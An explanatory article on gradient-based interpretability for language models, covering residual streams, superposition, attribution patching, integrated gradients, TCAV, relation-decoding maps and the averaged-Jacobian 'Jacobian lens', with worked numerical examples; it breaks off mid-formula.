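# Locating Interpretable Internal States in Neural Networks with Averaged Gradients

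## Hidden activations and the question of what they mean

Averaged-gradient methods help researchers find out what the internal numbers of a neural network stand for. A network that produces text computes with long lists of numbers, which its builders don't assign meanings in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one of the internal numbers changed slightly. A gradient computed on one text describes only that text. Averaging over many texts gives fixed directions inside the network, each belonging to a word the network is disposed to produce. Researchers use these directions to read what a network is working on before it writes anything. How far to trust these readings depends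 on what a hidden state is and what it takes for one to stand for something.

### From tokens to scores

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates these vectors, one layer after another. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and produces the next token. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) uses Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, in its worked example.

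The usual picture of what happens in between comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer takes this vector as its input, computes an update and adds the update back in. After layer ℓ the stream at a position is therefore a plain sum:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (update from layer 1) + … + (update from layer ℓ)

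where h_0 is the starting vector. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers only add, whatever layer 5 contributes is still there at layer 20, unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, and activations are what the methods in question try to read.

Part of each layer processes every position separately. The other part, attention, moves information from the stream at earlier tokens into the stream at later ones. A change to an activation at one position can therefore alter what the model produces there and at every later position.

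The model's last step is to multiply the final residual-stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. A token's score is (up to a rescaling) the dot product of its row with that vector, which is computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Because the matrix is the same for every text, it provides a fixed way to interpret the final vector, but the activation at layer 15 has no such built-in interpretation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". If the model reaches the answer by first identifying the spider, then some intermediate activation represents it, and the difficulty is identifying which activation does so and in what form.

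### A concept as a direction

Single entries of the vector are a poor place to look for meaning, because individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues also note that one could rotate the whole residual stream space, and the surrounding matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual entries there have no special status. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed sets of proportions across all the entries. Suppose activations had three entries and some concept had the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The activation (1, 5, 2) would then carry the concept at strength 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the 5 would have no effect because the direction's second entry is 0.

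The linear representation hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. For such a concept, the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats an old example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Counterexamples include concepts that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting parts of the space. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and add that a direction that successfully steers a behaviour need not be the only place where the model represents it.

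For vectors with 1,000 entries, at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles. According to *Representational Capacity* (2026), the number of these nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of entries. In superposition, a network uses them to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then interfere with one another, because an active concept looks like a faint trace of every concept whose direction is not quite perpendicular to its own.

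Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed when a network benefits from storing features that interfere with each other. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. In the simplest case, they compressed five features into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. This overlap did little harm because the features were seldom active together, and a nonlinear step at the output filtered out much of the noise.

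It is not settled whether large language models do the same. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, reported millions of interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Representational Capacity* takes this as direct evidence, because the model has far fewer dimensions than that. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because the technique used to find these features can yield interpretable ones without superposition. Their caution seems right, because the researcher chooses how many candidate features the technique may use, so a high count proves little by itself. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, for a fairly small set of concepts with human ratings, that related concepts point in related directions rather than nearly perpendicular ones. If so, a reading along one direction will also pick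 up some related concepts.

### Derivatives and the Jacobian

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes. If adding 0.01 to one entry of an activation raises the score of the token "eight" by 0.03, the derivative of that score with respect to that entry is about 3. With several entries and several outputs, there is one derivative for each pair of entry and output, and the table of these derivatives is the Jacobian.

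Take a toy network with two hidden numbers, a and b, and two outputs, y₁ = 3a + b and y₂ = a × b. At a = 2 and b = 1 the outputs are 7 and 2, and the Jacobian is:

| | response to a | response to b |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 3 | 1 |
| y₂ | 1 | 2 |

Raising a by 0.1 should raise y₁ by 0.3 and y₂ by 0.1, and it does. The table also covers changes in any other direction. If a rises by 0.1 and b falls by 0.1, the table predicts changes of 0.2 in y₁ and −0.1 in y₂, and the true changes are 0.2 and −0.11. The table approximates the network well for small steps but may not for large ones. If both changes are twenty times larger, the predicted change in y₂ is −2, but the true change is −6.

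Each row of the table is the gradient of one output. It measures how sensitive that output is to a and b, and it is also a direction in the hidden space. The row for y₂ is (1, 2), so y₂ increases fastest when b increases twice as much as a. When the output is a word's score, the direction is associated with that word.

The table also depends on the starting values of a and b. At a = 2 and b = −1, the row for y₂ becomes (−1, 2), so raising a now lowers y₂. The average of the two rows is (0, 2), which implies that a has no effect on y₂, although it has an effect in both states. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a Jacobian is reliable only near the state at which it was computed, and that an average of Jacobians need not behave like any one of them.

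In a transformer, the table holds the derivatives of each entry of the final residual-stream vector with respect to each entry of an activation at some middle layer. If the stream is 4,000 entries wide, the table has 16 million derivatives for every pair of positions. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix gives the derivatives of the token scores.

### Presence, use and report

The claim that a direction at layer 15 is the model's "spider" direction could mean that an observer can recover information about spiders from it. It could also mean that the model uses this information to reach its answer, or that the model could put the information into words if the occasion arose. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

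The standard tool for testing whether activations contain a piece of information is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. To test for grammatical number, a researcher records the activations for many sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the information is there. However, a powerful enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so a common check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), work with probes has established that the residual stream holds information well beyond what the next-token prediction contains.

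A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this clearly in models that process strings of brackets. Three quantities could be decoded from the activations: the nesting depth, a distance, and the top of the stack (the bracket that has to close next). Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on task performance, but blocking the attention link to the top of the stack ruined performance. Bracket strings are very different from English, but they have the advantage that the correct procedure is known exactly.

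Probes can also overstate the role of a state or miss one that matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Probes recovered the count very well from certain final-layer activations, but replacing those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. On trials where a language model had answered incorrectly, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe on the final layer still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance.

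A gradient gives some evidence about whether the model uses a direction because, unlike a probe, which the researcher attaches from outside, it follows the model's own computation from the activation to the output. If the output does not respond to small changes along a direction, that is evidence that the direction does not matter in that context. A strong response is only suggestive, because it shows what a change along the direction would do, and the activation itself may have no component along that direction. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which gradient-based maps highlighted parts of the input to which the model was insensitive. The stronger test is to intervene by removing the component, or replacing it with another, and observing the output. Even if removing it changes nothing, the model may keep a second copy elsewhere.

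A model that uses information may still be unable to report it. A model that continues a Spanish passage in Spanish must be using something about the language of the passage, but the same state would not necessarily supply the word "Spanish" if a user asked what the language was. Information can be present and fail to reach the output even when the question is direct. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared a linear readout of the hidden state with the model's Yes or No answers to the same questions about cause and effect. The readout matched the answer that the evidence supported much more often than the model's answers did. One possible explanation is geometric. As *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes, a probe can learn any direction that separates the answers, whereas the model's choice between two answer tokens depends only on the difference between their rows of the unembedding matrix.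 If the information lies along some other direction, a probe can read it but the model's answer does not express it.

A model may be able to say a word without being about to say it. For example, it may be able to name the spider when a user follows up, even if the spider never appears in its answer. A gradient on one prompt mixes the two, since it reflects whatever would change the output on that prompt. Averaging over many unrelated texts is an attempt to separate a standing disposition to say a word from the effects of one particular sentence. The central question is whether the average sensitivity of a model's outputs can identify internal states that an observer can read and that the model also uses.

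The best-known attempt is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For any activation, it produces a ranked list of the words that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across many texts.

Such a list should have some link to what the model says, since the method starts from effects on output words. The disputed claim is that the states behind the list also affect the model's unspoken reasoning. Anthropic compares the alternative to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. A list with "spider" near the top might track the reasoning in the same way. Testing this requires changing the entry to "ant" and seeing whether the answer goes from 8 to 6, because reading the list more closely would not show whether the state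 affects the answer.

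## Gradients taken on a single input

A gradient gives a rate of change, but the usual question about an activation is how much it contributed to the output. To get from one to the other, a researcher picks a reference value for the activation and multiplies the gradient by the difference. The product is an attribution. For an activation a, a reference value a′ and some score M, such as the model's score for the token "8":

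attribution = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

This number estimates how much M would change if a′ replaced a. With a′ = 0 it estimates the effect of deleting the activation.

The formula comes from the Taylor expansion, which writes the effect of a change δ = a′ − a as a series of terms:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. An attribution keeps only the first term. It is exact if M depends linearly on the activation, and close if δ is small. In the earlier toy network, the predicted change in a × b was 4 too high because it left out the second-order term. For a product of two numbers, that term equals the product of their changes, here 2 × (−2) = −4.

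### Saturation

The dropped terms can be much larger than the one that remains. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At x = 6 its output is 0.9975 and its slope is about 0.0025. Using the gradient to estimate how much the output would fall if x were set to 0 gives 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. But σ(0) is 0.5, so the true fall is about 0.50, more than thirty times the estimate. Anyone relying on the gradient would conclude that x hardly matters here, although setting it to 0 roughly halves the output.

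The gradient can also overestimate the effect of a change. At x = 0 the slope is 0.25, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise of 1.5 in the output when x increases to 6. The true rise is again about 0.50, since the sigmoid levels off below 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, repairs this by taking the gradient at many points between a baseline and the actual input. For the i-th entry of an input x with baseline x′, the attribution is:

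(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x)

In the sigmoid example, the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are 0.235, 0.149, 0.070, 0.028, 0.011 and 0.004. Their average, 0.083, multiplied by 6 is 0.498, almost exactly the true difference. This works because adding up a function's slope along a path recovers its total change. With several inputs, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

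The repair requires one gradient computation per point on the path and a choice of baseline. For images, the baseline could be a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested replacing every token's starting vector with zeros. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, found problems with this choice when they looked at the gradients along such a path in a language model. Close to the baseline, the input resembles nothing in the model's training data. The gradients there were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were, because of the attention sink, a tendency of language models to direct attention to the start of a text. These gradients dominated the average and hid the word that mattered. The computation also took about 100 times as long as a single gradient. Averaging along a path gives the right total, but the path can pass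 through states that the model never enters in use.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

Inside a network, a more natural reference is the same component's activation on a different prompt. Activation patching reruns the model on the original prompt with that activation copied in. In one test from *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first prompt names the city Barcelona and asks for its country, and the second does the same for Beijing. If copying a component's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run sharply lowers the probability of "Spain", that component matters to the answer.

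Each swap needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion candidate neurons, with each neuron counted separately at each token position. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, instead estimates the effect of each swap using the formula at the start of this section, with a′ taken from the other prompt. It needs only one run on each prompt and one gradient computation to produce estimates for all components.

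The estimate also has the saturation problem, most visibly in attention. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and the softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. A head that puts 99.75% of its weight on one token is as saturated as the sigmoid at 6, so the gradient is close to zero even though a different key would move the weight elsewhere.

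Cancellation causes a different error, in which a small relative error in one part of an effect becomes a large relative error in the total. Suppose a component raises a score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 indirectly, through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

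Both problems can hide important components. Researchers usually check the highest estimates with real swaps, so they catch components that the method overrated but miss those with wrongly low estimates. Kramár and colleagues proposed two remedies. For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the gradient computation, blocking one layer's contribution each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. On the Barcelona prompt in a 12-billion-parameter model, recomputing the attention weights brought most of the improvement for attention components. Even without the remedies, attribution patching found the important components with less computation than the other fast methods in their comparison.

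### Corrections since 2025

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) change how the gradient passes through the network by treating several nonlinear quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factors that rescale each vector. They tested the method on sentences such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Anna". For the outputs of the MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) in GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real swaps, while RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956. These figures come from one task with 100 prompt pairs, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates have the right size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses RelP.

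*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses self-repair in attention. When one token loses attention weight, others gain it and can make up for the loss, so the gradient understates each token's importance. The method flattens the attention weights before computing the gradient. It also holds the rescaling factors constant, as RelP does, and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities.

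These methods alter particular operations, but much of the error may arise elsewhere. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of a component's own activation function with the curvature of the final score as the component changes. The curvature of the final score was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the second-order Taylor term, ½ δᵀHδ, through the rest of the network, which takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient. The size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate also serves as a reliability score, and when it is near 1 or above, the error may be as large as the estimate.

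For the sigmoid at x = 6, with a planned change to 0, the first-order estimate is −0.015 and the second-order term is −0.044, so the score is about 3 and correctly flags the estimate as unreliable. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted fall to only 0.059, while the actual fall is 0.50. Because the change is too large for a single correction, Zhang and Wang also divide it into smaller steps and correct each one. Six steps give a predicted fall of 0.492. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 days of processor time per task for models of this size.

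Measuring some of the errors directly takes less computation. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) perform real swaps on a small sample of components. They then shift all the unmeasured estimates by the median error in that sample, and use the remaining swaps to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

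Zhang and colleagues also found that a component's error often recurs from prompt to prompt. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and their errors were in the same direction each time. Averaging over prompts does not remove such errors. When the researchers estimated each component's typical error from earlier prompts and subtracted it, the error in the average effects fell by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. But the same procedure raised the error by 52% for one model on the task of naming the recipient.

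### The influence of each input token

Gradients can also trace a prediction back to the words of the prompt. Tracing predictions to inputs is the oldest use of the idea. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used gradients to mark the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. In Jacobian Scopes, Liu and colleagues adapt this method to language models. For each input token t, they take the Jacobian J_t, which relates the token's starting vector to the final residual-stream vector, and choose a direction v in the final space. The token's influence is the length of the vector vᵀJ_t, which equals the largest shift along v, per unit of change, that a small change to the token's starting vector could cause. One gradient computation gives the influence of every token.

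The choice of v determines what the scores measure. In Semantic Scope, v is the target word's row of the unembedding matrix, so the scores show which tokens could most change that word's score. For example, when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model predicted "liberal" as a description of someone, the most influential token was "Columbia". Fisher Scope uses the direction along which the whole probability distribution is most sensitive, which suits translation, where several next words may be acceptable. Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector, whose length controls how concentrated the prediction is.

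To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. They used 1,000 story passages, 1,000 translations and six models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the stories, their measure of the fall was 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, 1.10 for integrated gradients, 1.28 for gradient times input, and between 1.30 and 1.32 for the three Scopes. The Scopes' advantage over gradient times input was therefore small. It was larger for Temperature Scope on the Qwen models, where Semantic Scope did slightly worse than gradient times input. A weakness of the test is that text with zeros in place of words is unlike anything the model normally processes, a problem Liu and colleagues identify in integrated gradients.

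An influence score is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the target's score. It also measures the effect a small change could have, not what the token contributed.

### An exact matrix for one input

All these estimates approximate the network. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to describe the network's output on a given input exactly, as a sum of matrix multiplications. A later version of the paper is titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*.

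The method relies on many transformer operations having the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. An example is the Swish function, x × σ(x), which some models use in their MLP layers. Golden freezes the multipliers, attention weights and rescaling factors at their values on the given input, then computes the Jacobian. The result, called the detached Jacobian, consists of one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's starting vector and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector.

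For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction matched the true vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. At the lower precisions used in the first version, rounding raised the error to about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the vector at all.

A single Swish function shows what freezing gains and what it gives up. At x = 2 the multiplier σ(2) is 0.881, while the ordinary slope is 1.091:

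| | Output at x = 2 | Change in output from x = 2 to x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.762 | 0.109 |
| Frozen multiplier (0.881) | 1.762 | 0.088 |
| Ordinary slope (1.091) | 2.182 | 0.109 |

Multiplying x by the frozen multiplier gives the exact output, but the multiplier wrongly predicts the effect of a small change in x. The ordinary slope predicts that effect well, but multiplying it by x doesn't give the output. Golden says that his matrices hold only at the input for which he computed them, and that even a nearby input would need new ones. The phrase "locally linear" in the title of the first version is therefore misleading, and the later version uses "pointwise" linear instead.

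Matching the output exactly on one input is also easier than it sounds. For any nonzero vector x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) turns x into y exactly, but it contains no information about how the network works. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and operations, but they still depend on what he chose to freeze. Take the product a × b with a = 2 and b = 1. Freezing a attributes the whole output to b, and freezing b attributes it all to a, yet both reproduce the output of 2 exactly. At products of this kind in the MLP layers, Golden freezes one factor, whereas Jafari and colleagues split the attribution equally between the two. Likewise, freezing the attention weights takes where each head attended as given, so the resulting matrices can't be used to explain why it attended there.

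The matrices do help explain an individual output. For the Marin prompt, a few directions account for most of their effect, and translating these directions into tokens gives words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", along with likely next words. Golden also computed a matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's processing of "Here is a painting of the". The model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that some of a matrix's content carries over to other texts, but Golden describes the results as a pilot and shows three examples. An exact account of one output does not establish what an activation means in other contexts. An analysis of the spider prompt might show precisely how the model arrived at "8" without showing whether the same direction stands for spiders in a story or a biology textbook.

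### Testing a concept across many inputs

An early method, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors* (TCAV), did test whether a direction mattered beyond a single input. Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The method starts from a concept that a person finds meaningful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises doctors. A map of important pixels can't show whether the concept "woman" affects the classifier's decisions, because the concept doesn't belong to any particular pixel.

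TCAV first trains a linear probe at a chosen layer to separate pictures that show the concept from pictures that don't. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary. For every picture in the class of interest, TCAV takes the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the class score. A positive result means that a small step towards the concept would raise that picture's class score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class with a positive result.

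Users can choose the concept after the network is trained, and they need only a set of examples. Kim and colleagues applied the method to standard image classifiers and a medical one, and left applying it to text for future work.

The TCAV score counts only how many results are positive, so it doesn't reflect their size. If a step towards the concept raised the class score by 0.01 for 80 pictures and lowered it by 5 for another 20, the TCAV score would be 0.8, although the average effect is about −1. Because TCAV uses gradients, it can also miss a concept to which the output has saturated. TCAV can only test directions that someone supplies, so it can't reveal that a language model is using a spider concept to count legs if nobody has collected examples of spiders.

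## Averaging gradients over many texts

TCAV counts how often a gradient is positive across many inputs. Averaging the gradients instead gives a fixed linear map that researchers can apply to activations from new texts. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) averaged gradients for one kind of fact at a time. The Jacobian lens averages them over ordinary text on any subject.

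### A linear map for one relation

Hernandez and colleagues studied facts that link a subject to an object through a relation, as "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. Halfway through the model, the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" carries many facts about him, including where he was born, and the words that follow determine which fact the model retrieves. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single matrix could retrieve the instrument of any musician.

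Let s be the subject's activation at a middle layer, and o the final vector from which the model predicts the first token of the object. Near an example with subject activation s₀ and output o₀, the first-order Taylor expansion gives:

o ≈ W s + b, where W = ∂o/∂s and b = o₀ − W s₀

The researchers computed W and b for eight examples of a relation, each time placing the other seven in front of the prompt as demonstrations, then averaged the results. The averaged matrix underestimated how far the output moves, so they multiplied it by a constant. For GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model used in most of their experiments, the constant was 2.25.

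They tried this on 47 relations. For 48% of them, the map predicted the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It also did better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. But no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time on the relation between a company and its chief executive, even though GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

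To test whether the model uses these maps, they inverted them to edit its activations. If o is the output for Miles Davis and o′ the output for the guitarist Cat Stevens, then adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to Miles Davis's activation should make the model answer "guitar". Inverting the whole matrix would amplify its weakest and noisiest directions, so they inverted only the strongest ones. On the relations they examined layer by layer, the edit worked about as well as replacing the first subject's activation with the second's.

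The maps can also recover facts that are missing from the model's output. In one experiment, each prompt contained a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the start of the same sentence. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer for only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the researchers applied the relation's map to the activation at "England", the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

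Like a TCAV concept, each map needs its own set of examples, and it can answer only the question for which someone built it.

### Definition of the Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* removes the relation from the recipe. Gurnee and colleagues took 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text resembling a model's training data, and averaged over every position in them. For each layer ℓ, the averaged Jacobian is:

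J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, source positions t and target positions t′ ≥ t

The source position t is where a small change enters the residual stream, and the target position t′ is where its effect on the final vector appears. Targets before t don't count, because a change can't affect earlier positions. The result is one square matrix per layer.

Counting later targets matters because models often compute information well before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Neel Nanda wrote at Anthropic's request, gives an example. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago". "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear a little later, so a gradient that counted only the prediction at "Jordan" would mostly miss the link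 between the model's state there and "basketball".

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, researchers multiply it by the layer's averaged Jacobian and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Researchers sort the resulting probabilities and look at the top few words. *J-Space* gives an example from Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appears at layer 21 and tops the list from layer 22 to layer 24. At layer 25, the list shifts to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

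The matrix W_U J_ℓ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is that token's lens vector, which is its direction in the activation space of layer ℓ. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its lens vector with the activation. In many models, the normalisation also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, which must then be included in the lens vector.

The formula has no equivalent of b, the constant term in the map for a single relation, which would add the same vector to every readout. Without it, J_ℓh estimates the change that h makes compared with an activation of zero, as an attribution does when the reference value is zero. Activations are far from zero, so the readout is prone to the same errors as other first-order estimates. Normalisation removes the scale of J_ℓh, so Hernandez and colleagues' correction factor is unnecessary here.

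A lens vector is only roughly the average gradient of a token's score. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that the derivative of the normalisation step varies with the text, so averaging derivatives of the final vector differs from averaging derivatives of the scores. Suppose that, before normalisation, a word's gradient is (1, 0) in one text and (0, 2) in another. Their average is (0.5, 1), which is larger in the second entry. Now suppose that the final vector is four times as long in the second text, and that normalisation simply multiplies the first gradient by 1 and the second by 0.25. The average after normalisation is (0.5, 0.25), which is larger in the first entry. The Jacobian lens therefore gives more weight to texts with long final vectors than averaged score gradients do.

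### Computing the matrix

The computation relies on backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients. A backward pass starts from one number at the output and works back through the network to find its derivative with respect to every activation. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a text and store the activations.
2. Choose one entry i of the final vector, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass from this sum. At each layer and position, this gives the gradient of the sum.
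3. Average the gradients over source positions. The result is row i of the text's matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every entry, then average the matrices over all texts.

The sum in step 2 saves a lot of computation. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one backward pass covers all the target positions. The same pass also covers all layers, because it goes through the later layers to reach the earlier ones. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the method to Mamba models (a different architecture from the transformer), writes the whole estimator as the average derivative of the summed final vectors.

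Steps 2 and 3 treat targets and sources differently, summing over one and averaging over the other, whereas the definition averages over pairs. For texts of equal length the difference disappears. A text with S positions has S(S + 1)/2 pairs in which the target is at or after the source. Writing J_t,t′ for the Jacobian of one pair:

(1/S) × (sum of J_t,t′ over all pairs) = ((S + 1)/2) × (average of J_t,t′ over all pairs)

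If every text has 128 tokens, the factor is always 64.5, so it only changes the overall scale, which normalisation removes. If the texts differ in length, longer ones count for more. For example, the factor is 64 for a text of 127 tokens and 128 for one of 255, so the longer text's pair average has twice the weight.

*JLence*, an independent implementation, checks this arithmetic at the last layer. There, a change at one position passes unaltered to the final vector at that position and affects no other position. Of the S(S + 1)/2 pairs, S therefore have the identity matrix as their derivative, and the rest have zero. The average over pairs should then have 2/(S + 1) on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *JLence* found exactly that on four models. Multiplying by (S + 1)/2 gives the identity matrix, so the lens reproduces the model's own output at the last layer.

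Averaging over pairs gives the start of each text more influence than the end. In a 128-token text, the first token is the source in 128 pairs and the last token in only one, and tokens in the first half are the source in about three quarters of all pairs. The attention sink also distorts gradients at the first few tokens, so some implementations skip the first 16 positions. Gurnee and colleagues left out the first several tokens and saw no meaningful improvement.

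### An example with two entries

Suppose a network's residual stream has two entries and its vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. A's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 1). In two texts, the Jacobians from a middle layer to the final vector are:

| | Row for the first final entry | Row for the second final entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Text 2 | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |
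| Average | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

In both texts, later layers add a multiple of the second entry to the first, but the multiple differs. For the activation h = (0, 1), applying the unembedding directly gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. The averaged Jacobian turns h into (2, 1), which puts A first, with a probability of about 0.65 after normalisation and softmax. The direct readout ranks B first because it leaves out what the later layers usually do with the second entry.

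The lens vectors are the rows of W_U J. Because the unembedding matrix here is the identity, they appear in the last row of the table as (1, 2) for A and (0, 1) for B. Their dot products with h are 2 and 1, as before. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so an activation that scores highly for one will usually score highly for the other.

### Changing an activation along lens vectors

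Researchers can also use lens vectors to alter an activation and see how the model's behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues use three kinds of intervention, at one or more layers and token positions.

Steering adds a multiple of a lens vector to the activation:

h ← h + αv

where the researcher chooses the strength α. Adding half of A's lens vector to (0, 1) gives (0.5, 2). A's lens score rises from 2 to 4.5, but B's also rises, from 1 to 2, because the vectors overlap. Hernandez and colleagues' approach of inverting the matrix would instead look for the shift that changes only A. That shift is (2.5, 0), which raises A's score by the same 2.5 and leaves B's alone. A lens vector is the direction to which a word's score is most sensitive, so moving along it can also affect other words.

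Ablation removes the component of the activation along a lens vector:

h ← h − ((h · v)/(v · v)) v

Removing A's component from (0, 1) leaves (−0.4, 0.2). A's score falls to 0, as intended, but B's also falls, from 1 to 0.2. If the model then made a mistake, this ablation alone couldn't show which of the two changes caused it.

The coordinate swap replaces one concept with another, such as the spider with an ant. It first expresses the relevant part of the activation as a combination of the two lens vectors, then exchanges the two coefficients:

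c = pinv(V) h

h ← h + V(swap(c) − c)

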